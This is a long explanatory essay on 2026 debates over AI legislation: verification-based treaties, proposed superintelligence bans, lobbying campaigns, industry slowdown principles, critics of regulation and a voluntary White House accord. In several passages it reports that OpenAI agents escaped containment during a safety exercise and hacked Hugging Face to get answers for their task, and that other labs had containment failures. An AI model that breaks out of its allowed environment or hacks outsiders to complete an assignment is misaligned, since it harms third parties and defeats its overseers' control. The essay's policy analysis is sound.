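In the Plan A scenario, each country tracks down the other's chips and sends auditors into its data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote small parts of the scenario, reports the team's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A country that hid the rest would need more than a decade to build anything decisive with them. The technology for checking what happens inside a data centre would take another year or two to develop.

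The plan includes surprisingly little for Congress to pass in the meantime. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast in August 2026 that the scenario has an "AI Transparency Act of 2027" and some other incremental reforms. He called them good but said the companies would still be racing. Nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China.

He regretted that choice. He now thinks serious domestic rules should come first, because they would be easier to pass and because China would be more likely to join a system that America had already begun to use. This reverses the plan's order, and he changed his mind within a month of publishing it.

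For the near term, the plan mostly adds preparation. In its *Plan A* follow-up post, the AI Futures Project asks for work on verification technology, on designing a regulator that industry cannot capture, and on making it easier for the government to hire technical staff. The team says it is especially unsure about the American domestic governance part of the scenario, which is outside its main expertise. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, one supporter asked which bill to show their political representatives. Someone replied by asking why they didn't push for a complete halt instead.

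Kokotajlo also told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". Under the full plan, they would be required to publish all their new AI research and training. An evaluator who had spent months assessing the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems welcomed the idea in *Total research transparency would be nice*. At present, outside evaluators have to justify each piece of information they want to publish.

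But a critic in the debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted almost the opposite: to limit advanced AI knowledge to researchers with a security clearance and make it a serious crime to pass it on. The critic feared that researchers would discover a much more efficient way to train AI that could produce a superhuman system on modest hardware. Watching large data centres would then be useless, and publishing the research would spread the discovery. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. Who is right depends partly on how much computing power a dangerous system will need, which nobody knows.

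### Whose story is it?

As that exchange suggests, the main problem with scenarios is that their writers choose what goes into them. The AI Futures Project admits that a detailed story can make its writers too confident, because people tend to think an event more likely once they can picture it. It recommends writing several stories with different starting points. As of July 2026, however, it knew of no rival plan published in nearly as much depth as its own.

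One reader of *AI 2040* said the scenario seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as inseparable from competition with China, whereas most politicians treat them as two separate subjects. The reader also thought it strange that the US government doesn't take over the AI companies in any version of the story, since voters dislike the companies and the Defense Production Act of 1950 might allow it. Another reader had earlier objected to the test of whether everyone is following their interests, arguing that President Trump's tariffs and changing export policies do not seem to follow anyone's interests.

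Small technical assumptions matter as well. Under Plan A, the world keeps building data centres while governments limit what companies do with them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this extra computing power "dry tinder", because it would make the race much faster if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. To address this, his plan has the two countries destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. But a follow-up post from his organisation estimates that cutting computing power tenfold would slow the decisive stage of AI progress about sixfold, rather than the roughly threefold he had guessed. When estimates from the same organisation differ by a factor of two, outsiders can't be sure how dangerous the plan would be if it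 collapsed.

### Acting without a forecast

Some people have tried to choose measures without first deciding how AI will develop. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for steps that would have few downsides even if AI never becomes very dangerous. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm. They want measures that target only the most dangerous kinds of AI development, without holding back the use of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse.

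Their list overlaps with Marsh's. They would give the government's testing body, CAISI, at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials directly. They would also fund verification technology, a field in which they say barely 50 people work worldwide. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly argues that governments should become capable of regulating AI well while avoiding heavy rules for now.

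Support from people with such different outlooks is some evidence in favour of these preparations. But choosing "low regret" measures protects against wasting money if AI turns out to be safe, whereas Muehlhauser feared making things worse if AI turns out to be dangerous. Extending America's lead over China, one of the Institute for Progress's seven areas, may well be cheap, but Marsh isn't sure whether it would make a deal with China more or less likely.

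Waiting could also help or harm. Marsh points out that a deal becomes harder to check every year, since the world has more chips to find and China makes more of its own. If verification takes two years to develop and governments begin only when a crisis arrives, they will face the crisis without it. On the other hand, a government that waits may learn which danger is real and avoid a law it would regret. But Green-Lowe would say that a field cannot keep citing ignorance indefinitely.

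How much anyone should fear a backfire also depends on how bad they expect things to be without new laws. Hilton put the risk at around 10%. At that level, a measure can cut the risk by at most ten points, but a very bad one could in principle add far more, so caution makes sense. The critic who wanted AI knowledge kept secret put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the companies carry on as they are. For someone who believes that, a bad law could add at most two points, so they will worry much less about whether a law might backfire than about whether it is strong enough to matter.

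## The case that the agreed measures are too weak

Some advocates expect superintelligence to arrive soon and probably kill everyone. They consider a law that makes developers publish safety plans nearly useless, because publishing a plan does not make a system safe, and a test prevents nothing unless someone acts on the result. They want to call for a halt to frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, even if neither can pass soon, and to win over politicians and voters in the meantime.

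Critics who consider the agreed measures too weak gained an example in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to find answers for their assignment. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. Lighter laws rely on the kind of exercise that the agents escaped.

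But the episode also supports disclosure, a measure that advocates of a ban consider too weak. The public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible because the company disclosed it. That disclosure gave the advocates some of their best evidence, and Sanders cited the attack when he announced his ban.

### From a six-month pause to a treaty

The demands have grown since 2023. An open letter that year asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Months later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

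In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which demands "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A draft bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how a government would enforce the ban until then.

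*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes further and proposes a treaty. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that moves towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the governments would not trust each other.

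The treaty would also stop research that makes cheating harder to detect, including research on more efficient training methods that could make watching large data centres useless. This part would be harder to police than a limit on large data centres, because researchers can work out a new method on a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

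### Briefing politicians about extinction

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, is trying to create that will. Its plan, set out in *How to Help*, is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then persuade politicians in important countries to adopt them. The group offers supporters policy briefs to take to officials and says it also has draft bills.

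The campaign began in Britain in September 2024. ControlAI's staff met politicians, explained the extinction risk and asked them to sign a public statement. They hoped each signature would make it easier for other politicians to speak up by showing that a colleague took the danger seriously.

ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff only. The sample was 42% members of the House of Commons, 35% members of the House of Lords, and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

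By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Some signed by email or before their meeting had started, so dividing signatures by meetings, which gives 78%, would overstate how often meetings worked. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a review based on ControlAI's own data, excludes those people and puts the success rate at about 48.5%. That is impressive for a campaign that began with no parliamentary contacts and had about three people working on it.

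The count shows that a small group can get politicians to listen, and that many politicians will publicly endorse a concern about extinction once somebody explains it. But those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation, so the count does not show that half of Parliament would sign. Signatories from the Commons are still only about 7% of its 650 members.

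A signature also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a law. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says its British supporters recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, but a politician can believe that and want nothing stronger than audits. A better measure of support would be how many signatories vote for a ban when they stand to lose something by it, such as their own party's backing.

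ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced as a private member's bill, without government backing. Such bills very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. In the United States, ControlAI argues for a global prohibition and has briefed more than 100 people since mid-2025, counting both members of Congress and their staff.

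### The Sanders-Casar ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of other advanced AI. The permanent ban is stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let development resume once scientists and the public were satisfied.

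The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, covered any system that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The later release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds" people "across most domains". Both also include any system capable of disempowering humanity.

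The first wording might have banned products already on sale, since the best current models arguably match people at a broad range of tasks. The second is narrower but hard to enforce in time, because an inspector can't measure how a system performs in most domains until a company has built it, which is what the ban is meant to prevent.

The sponsors try to solve this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. An inspector could test for these earlier. But researchers have caught existing models lying in experiments, so the deception clause, read literally, could cover systems that millions of people use. Casar said the bill would not pause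 all AI.

The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing advanced AI and get its approval before release. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

Because the pause depends on the department, the president would have a lot of control over its length. A president who disliked AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving department jobs unfilled, while one who disliked the pause could end it quickly with lenient rules. Sanders used a similar design in an earlier bill from March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would stop construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public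 from AI.

The ban had no bill number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass. Several employees of AI companies supported it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors without endorsing their bill and called for a more measured approach.

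Congress looks very unlikely to pass the bill before it lapses on 3 January 2027. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers. Democrats have now won both. But Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", so the sponsors would probably need two thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

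### Khanna's ban on self-improving AI

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents Silicon Valley, supports the Sanders-Casar bill and has planned his own, the Human Control Over AI Act (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). That bill mainly targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people doing the work.

Khanna announced the plan on 28 September 2026 but had not yet introduced a bill. According to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, the ban would last until the federal government had suitable safeguards. A new agency would write and enforce the rules, and independent auditors inside every frontier company would report to it. Developers who disabled a kill switch or containment system, or who knowingly released an unauthorised system, could face criminal charges.

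In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna says that banning self-improving AI "should not be controversial". He may be right about a system that trains itself with no human help, because by his own account nobody can build one yet, so a ban would take nothing away from anyone today.

Much of the controversy is about systems that still need some human help. In the same month, Amodei warned that AI was already rapidly improving itself, so he and Khanna seem to be using the term for different things. If the law banned only research with no human involvement, a company could automate nearly everything and keep one employee to approve each step. If it banned any use of AI in AI research, it would outlaw work that companies already do. Khanna's bill will need to set a limit somewhere between the two, and people who support his slogan may disagree about where.

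### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, made slowing down a respectable position in the industry. He warned that within a year an incident like the Hugging Face attack could end with AI "taking over the entire internet", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed that development should slow down.

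Some politicians wanted stronger measures. Khanna complained that Amodei had not asked for a ban on self-improving AI or for criminal penalties. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, welcomed the evaluators but said they would have limited effect if Anthropic could not control its models. Lieu asked Amodei to certify that the company could turn its models off.

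On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and give evaluators the same access as employees. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future models. They would also have to improve their safeguards as their models became more capable.

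The waiting period would matter most if AI progress became very fast. If a company takes 180 days to develop each model with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait raises that to 270 days, and four generations take about three years instead of two. If AI cut the development time to 30 days, the same wait would raise it to 120 days and make progress four times slower. These figures are invented, and they exaggerate the delay because the company could keep working with its older model during the wait. Once the wait ends, the company can continue unless another rule stops it.

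Anthropic has adopted some of this itself. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. But the company plans to test a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law fits the usual argument for binding rules.

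Amodei still rejects a ban. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first and companies can build it safely. The company he runs would lose a great deal from a ban, which is a reason to check his arguments but does not make them wrong.

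The main proposals differ in what would make a company stop:

| Proposal | When a developer would have to stop |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | When the commerce secretary acts against an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Amodei's principles | For 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve others, and when safeguards fall behind capabilities |
| Khanna's planned bill | Before building AI that improves itself without people, until federal safeguards exist |
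| Sanders-Casar bill | At once for advanced AI, until the new department has rules, and permanently for superintelligence |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | At once for training and research beyond the agreed limits, until it can continue without the risks |

Even the FRONTIER Act, described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, includes a power to stop development, but officials would have to show that the risk is imminent. If they thought a new system had a 10% chance of escaping control, they might struggle to show this, and the work would go on. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, the work could not start until scientists agreed that it was safe, and they do not agree now.

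Someone who thinks today's safeguards are hopeless could treat Amodei's fifth principle as a ban, but only if the officials applying it shared that view. Supporters of a ban don't want to depend on those officials' judgement.

### How much a small chance of a ban is worth

The argument for holding out for a ban depends heavily on how dangerous superintelligence is. Suppose an advocate thinks the chance of catastrophe is 80% and has time for only one campaign. A campaign for audits has a 50% chance of success, and audits would cut the risk by one percentage point, so the campaign would cut it by half a point on average. A ban would cut the risk by 60 points. Campaigning for a ban is then better if it raises the chance of getting one by more than about 0.8 percentage points (0.5 ÷ 60).

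If an advocate puts the risk at 10% and thinks a ban would halve it, the campaign has to raise the chance of a ban by more than ten percentage points (0.5 ÷ 5).

This explains why long odds in Congress don't discourage people who expect the worst. But nobody can tell whether a campaign raises the chance of a ban by 0.5 or 2 percentage points, and with these numbers the choice depends on which it is. The comparison also assumes that an advocate can't ask for both, but Khanna's bill would combine a ban with auditors and an agency.

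If superintelligence is only two or three years away, audits may be too weak and a slow campaign to change public opinion may take too long. Supporters of such a campaign can reply that opinion moves quickly after a shock. Within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a slowdown and two members of Congress had proposed a ban. But Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" in the same month.

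### Who would enforce a ban?

Supporters of modest laws reply that a ban needs institutions that modest laws could build. To enforce a ban, officials have to know which companies are training large models, be able to read their test results and have the authority to enter their buildings. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a department from scratch while the whole industry waited for it. If the government already had a licensing office with experienced staff, the pause could be shorter and the rules better.

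In the release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, Sanders compares AI development to driving fast towards a cliff, where the driver has to brake, not just ease off the accelerator. His bill would stop the work first and build the department during the pause, so the public would not be exposed to the danger while officials learned their jobs.

That is a good answer if Congress is willing to pass the bill. If it isn't, the country gets neither the pause nor the department. Holding out makes more sense if an audit law would reduce the pressure for a ban, and less sense if it would give officials evidence and powers they could use later.

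### If only one country stops

The other common reply is that an American ban would move development abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed rushing to regulate, warned that "we will lose the race to China". Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

If Chinese developers were nine months behind American ones and kept working at the same speed, a ban by the United States alone would delay the first superintelligence by roughly nine months. The delay would be longer if Chinese companies relied on copying American models, and shorter if American researchers took their knowledge abroad.

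Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on who would build superintelligence more safely. People who think it would kill everyone whichever country built it would gain nine months and lose nothing by their own reckoning, but those who think a careful American company might succeed where a hurried Chinese one would fail could see the ban as a disaster. Amodei wants tighter export controls for the latter reason, since he thinks a bigger lead would give American companies room to be careful.

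Supporters of a ban answer that they want other countries to stop too. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and Khanna wants a treaty with China that both sides can verify. He argues that China's leaders don't want to lose control of AI either, and that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to them because their society is more closed. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to begin talks about AI risks, but that is much less than agreeing to a ban with inspectors.

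The MIRI treaty deals with the problem most directly, because the United States and China would stop together and check on each other. The Sanders-Casar bill would start the American pause at once and leave negotiations with China for later. Its sponsors could make the pause conditional on China accepting the same limits, but American companies would then keep working until it did.

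## The case for holding back

Many opponents of AI laws object even to measures much milder than a ban, including licences, chip tracking and liability rules. Some say nobody has shown that the danger is real. Others say that rules written now will fit the wrong technology, give power to big companies or the government, or deprive people of the benefits of AI and help China catch up. Each of these arguments counts against different measures, though people often combine them.

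### Cowen's reply to the twelve ideas

The economist Tyler Cowen used several of these arguments in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post responding to Luke Muehlhauser's twelve ideas. He said he could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, and pointed out that each new iPhone needs a regulator's consent, which hasn't held back progress much. He couldn't judge chip tracking, licences for frontier models, security rules or safety tests without knowing how strict the standards would be and who would decide. He raised no specific objection to incident reports, safety research, an antitrust exemption or emergency shutdown.

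Cowen firmly rejected security features on advanced chips, which could let officials monitor what a chip is doing or shut it down remotely. He thought this looked like "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned" and expected it to drive a lot of activity underground. He also complained that the fears behind Muehlhauser's list had "never even been modeled". Part of the disagreement may be about scope, since Cowen asked whether he could still bring in a computer from Mexico, while Muehlhauser was writing about the cutting-edge chips that companies use to train frontier models.

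Cowen also opposed making the supplier of a general-purpose technology liable for harm. That makes sense when a customer misuses a model, just as a power company doesn't pay when a burglar uses an electric drill. The comparison doesn't apply to the case where OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face, because no customer was responsible.

He also asked why a list with so many regulations included nothing about cutting government subsidies for AI. He made a joke of it, but the question is fair. A government that wants to slow AI progress could stop subsidizing it without needing new powers. Muehlhauser himself had begun to doubt the subsidies.

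### Is the danger too speculative?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a much fuller case for doubting the danger. By "normal" they mean like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity because factory owners had yet to redesign their buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws.

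Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its developer's intentions and does enormous harm, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. With AI, nobody has similar past events to count or a precise model to calculate from, so an estimate such as Hilton's 10% is a personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

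This is a serious objection to any calculation that begins with a probability of catastrophe. But it also applies to people who are confident that the risk is tiny, and a legislator who votes against a safety law is relying on a guess too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to weed out dangerous systems before trusting them with anything important. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it had any real power.

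The incidents of summer 2026 complicate this argument. Within a few weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, which was supposed to catch bad behaviour.

A hacked company is far less serious than extinction or "mass casualties." Casper and colleagues quote a letter opposing California's SB 1047 in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others saw little scientific evidence for the latter. People who doubted that AI agents would attack outsiders unprompted now have to change their minds, but people who doubt that AI could kill everyone can reasonably say that the incidents don't settle that question.

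### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Governments might do this with licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They think such limits can't last, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, training keeps getting cheaper and criminals can ignore licensing rules. The limits would also make everyone depend on a few models, so that one flaw could affect thousands of products, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

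"AI as Normal Technology" argues for resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the paper recommends putting more effort into email filters, browser security and staff training than into building a model that nobody can misuse. Against biological weapons, it recommends screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

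They returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and in need of stronger justification, if it restricts people before any harm has appeared, burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary testing before release is mild by this standard. They call export controls on chips "modest" but say they do little to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

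A delay of a few months can still matter. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and the software companies need 90 days to fix them. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have up to 90 days to use the flaws. If the software companies get it 60 days early, attackers have at most 30. These numbers are invented, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept the principle, writing that testing before release could give defenders more time. A short restriction can therefore be part of a resilience policy.

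Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical evidence comes from cybersecurity. Automated tools, many of which anyone could download, have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Defenders used these tools to fix their own systems, and security improved. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Societies could learn from those attacks because they survived them, but an engineered pandemic might leave less room for learning.

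Some of their recommendations could also backfire. They want governments to promote competition, including through open-weight models, but concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say policies should be robust, but promoting open-weight models isn't. They also advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

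### Rules for the wrong technology

Someone can take AI's dangers seriously and still think it is too early to legislate. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. Yet Ball opposes most AI regulation, and he told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now works for a company that laws on frontier AI would regulate.

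Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of how a law could lock in the wrong categories. A legislature might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though some systems decide claims and others only read scanned forms. It might make the developer of a general model responsible for every product that other companies build with it, which the developer can't foresee. Or it might treat every decision as either fully automated or not, which would give companies no reason to try better forms of human oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor say these are reasons to write flexible laws, not arguments against regulation.

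To avoid part of the problem, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier laws cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. A law about companies should stay workable longer than one that defines dangerous models, because a company remains easy to identify when its technology changes. But such a law could miss a small team that finds a cheap way to build something dangerous.

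By 2026, Ball was writing about a government that could no longer stay out of AI. His essay on Anthropic and the US government, *Leviathan Waking* (2026), begins by imagining a country with a large drug industry and no Food and Drug Administration. Some of its officials boast that they don't license drugs. Then a drug developer comes forward with a warning. According to Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), Ball argued strongly against broad rules written in advance in a post that spring, but admitted that some cyber and biological risks are hard to dismiss.

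Ball told Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". That works when the first disaster is small enough to learn from. It also assumes that a later law would be better, but by the time a danger is obvious, companies have built products and data centres expecting no rules, and they have lobbyists to defend them. Lawmakers are also likely to write laws in a hurry after a disaster, and what they create can last. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the FBI's surveillance powers grew in response to terrorism with dynamite.

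Early rules are sometimes easier to undo than Ball fears. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Colorado replaced its AI Act within two years. Giving a rule an expiry date, or giving a regulator the power to update its details, may therefore prevent lock-in better than waiting would. Winter and Bullock write that "delay carries its own risks", though they accept that uncertainty makes it tempting to wait.

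### Who gains power from a law?

In CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023), Michael Frank warned about "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from new rivals. He wrote that if OpenAI and DeepMind were still ahead in 20 years, it should be because they made the best and safest AI, not because regulation had kept competitors out.

The worry makes sense because some compliance costs are the same regardless of company size. If a law costs each developer $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Lawmakers can avoid most of this problem by exempting small companies, and Frank himself suggested that Congress could require AI companies above a certain size to appoint a chief safety officer. The argument is stronger against licences, because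 officials would decide who may enter the market and established companies would lobby them.

Others are more afraid of the government than of big companies. The essay *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that politicians tend to protect small, well-organised groups at everyone else's expense. Its claim that no government would seriously consider regulating misalignment is no longer true, as the bills of 2026 show.

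Narayanan and Kapoor expect government powers over AI to keep growing. A government determined to stop dangerous models from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, and might end up approving every release or controlling where researchers can travel. They ask supporters of such powers to say where they would stop. They see an early warning in the US government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

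But that example also counts against holding back. Officials took that step when the country had no general law on frontier AI. Blocking new laws leaves officials with older powers that Congress did not write for AI. A new law could set limits and let companies appeal.

### Lost benefits and China

According to Winter and Bullock, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer wants "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. They think the history of technology gives this view some support. Calls to prevent speculative AI disasters resemble earlier calls to regulate nuclear energy, which they suggest went too far. Lost benefits are also easy to overlook, because people can't know that a drug AI never helped discover might have cured them.

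Cowen, Frank, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't give measured costs, which would help to test this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the benefits people would lose from restrictions on AI can't be reliably quantified. The Center for AI Policy's cost estimate was only a forecast for its own proposal. Without better numbers, it is hard to go beyond the obvious point that requiring reports delays useful products much less than requiring a licence or imposing a pause.

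People who worry about competition from China can also support some AI laws. *A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker 2024), published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, calls continued American leadership imperative and criticises "gratuitous regulation". Yet it also recommends compulsory incident reports and government oversight of training for the strongest models. Whitaker thinks a few rules aimed at national security are compatible with staying ahead.

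Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on America's lead. They think rival states can match the best American models within months, and that a country's power depends heavily on how widely its businesses use AI. If they are right, a safety test that delays a model by a few weeks would do America little harm. People who consider the lead decisive have more reason to fear delay, but also more reason to support security rules that keep China from stealing models.

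Someone can favour holding back without thinking AI is ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but suggests that their policy conclusions may be correct. On this view, AI is so powerful that America must not slow work on its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly sided with the critics of regulation. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) included a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". In June 2026, after frontier models raised fears about cybersecurity, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

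On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

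The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- controls to monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and oversees the rest

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common way of testing models. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration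 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The Accord avoids the problem of outdated laws, since the companies can change their standards whenever they like. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. An auditor who is too strict may lose the client, and the public may never hear why.

It also does little about regulatory moats. The signatories will meet regularly to develop industry standards, which the government might later turn into law. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards. Some of the largest companies would then write rules for their smaller competitors.

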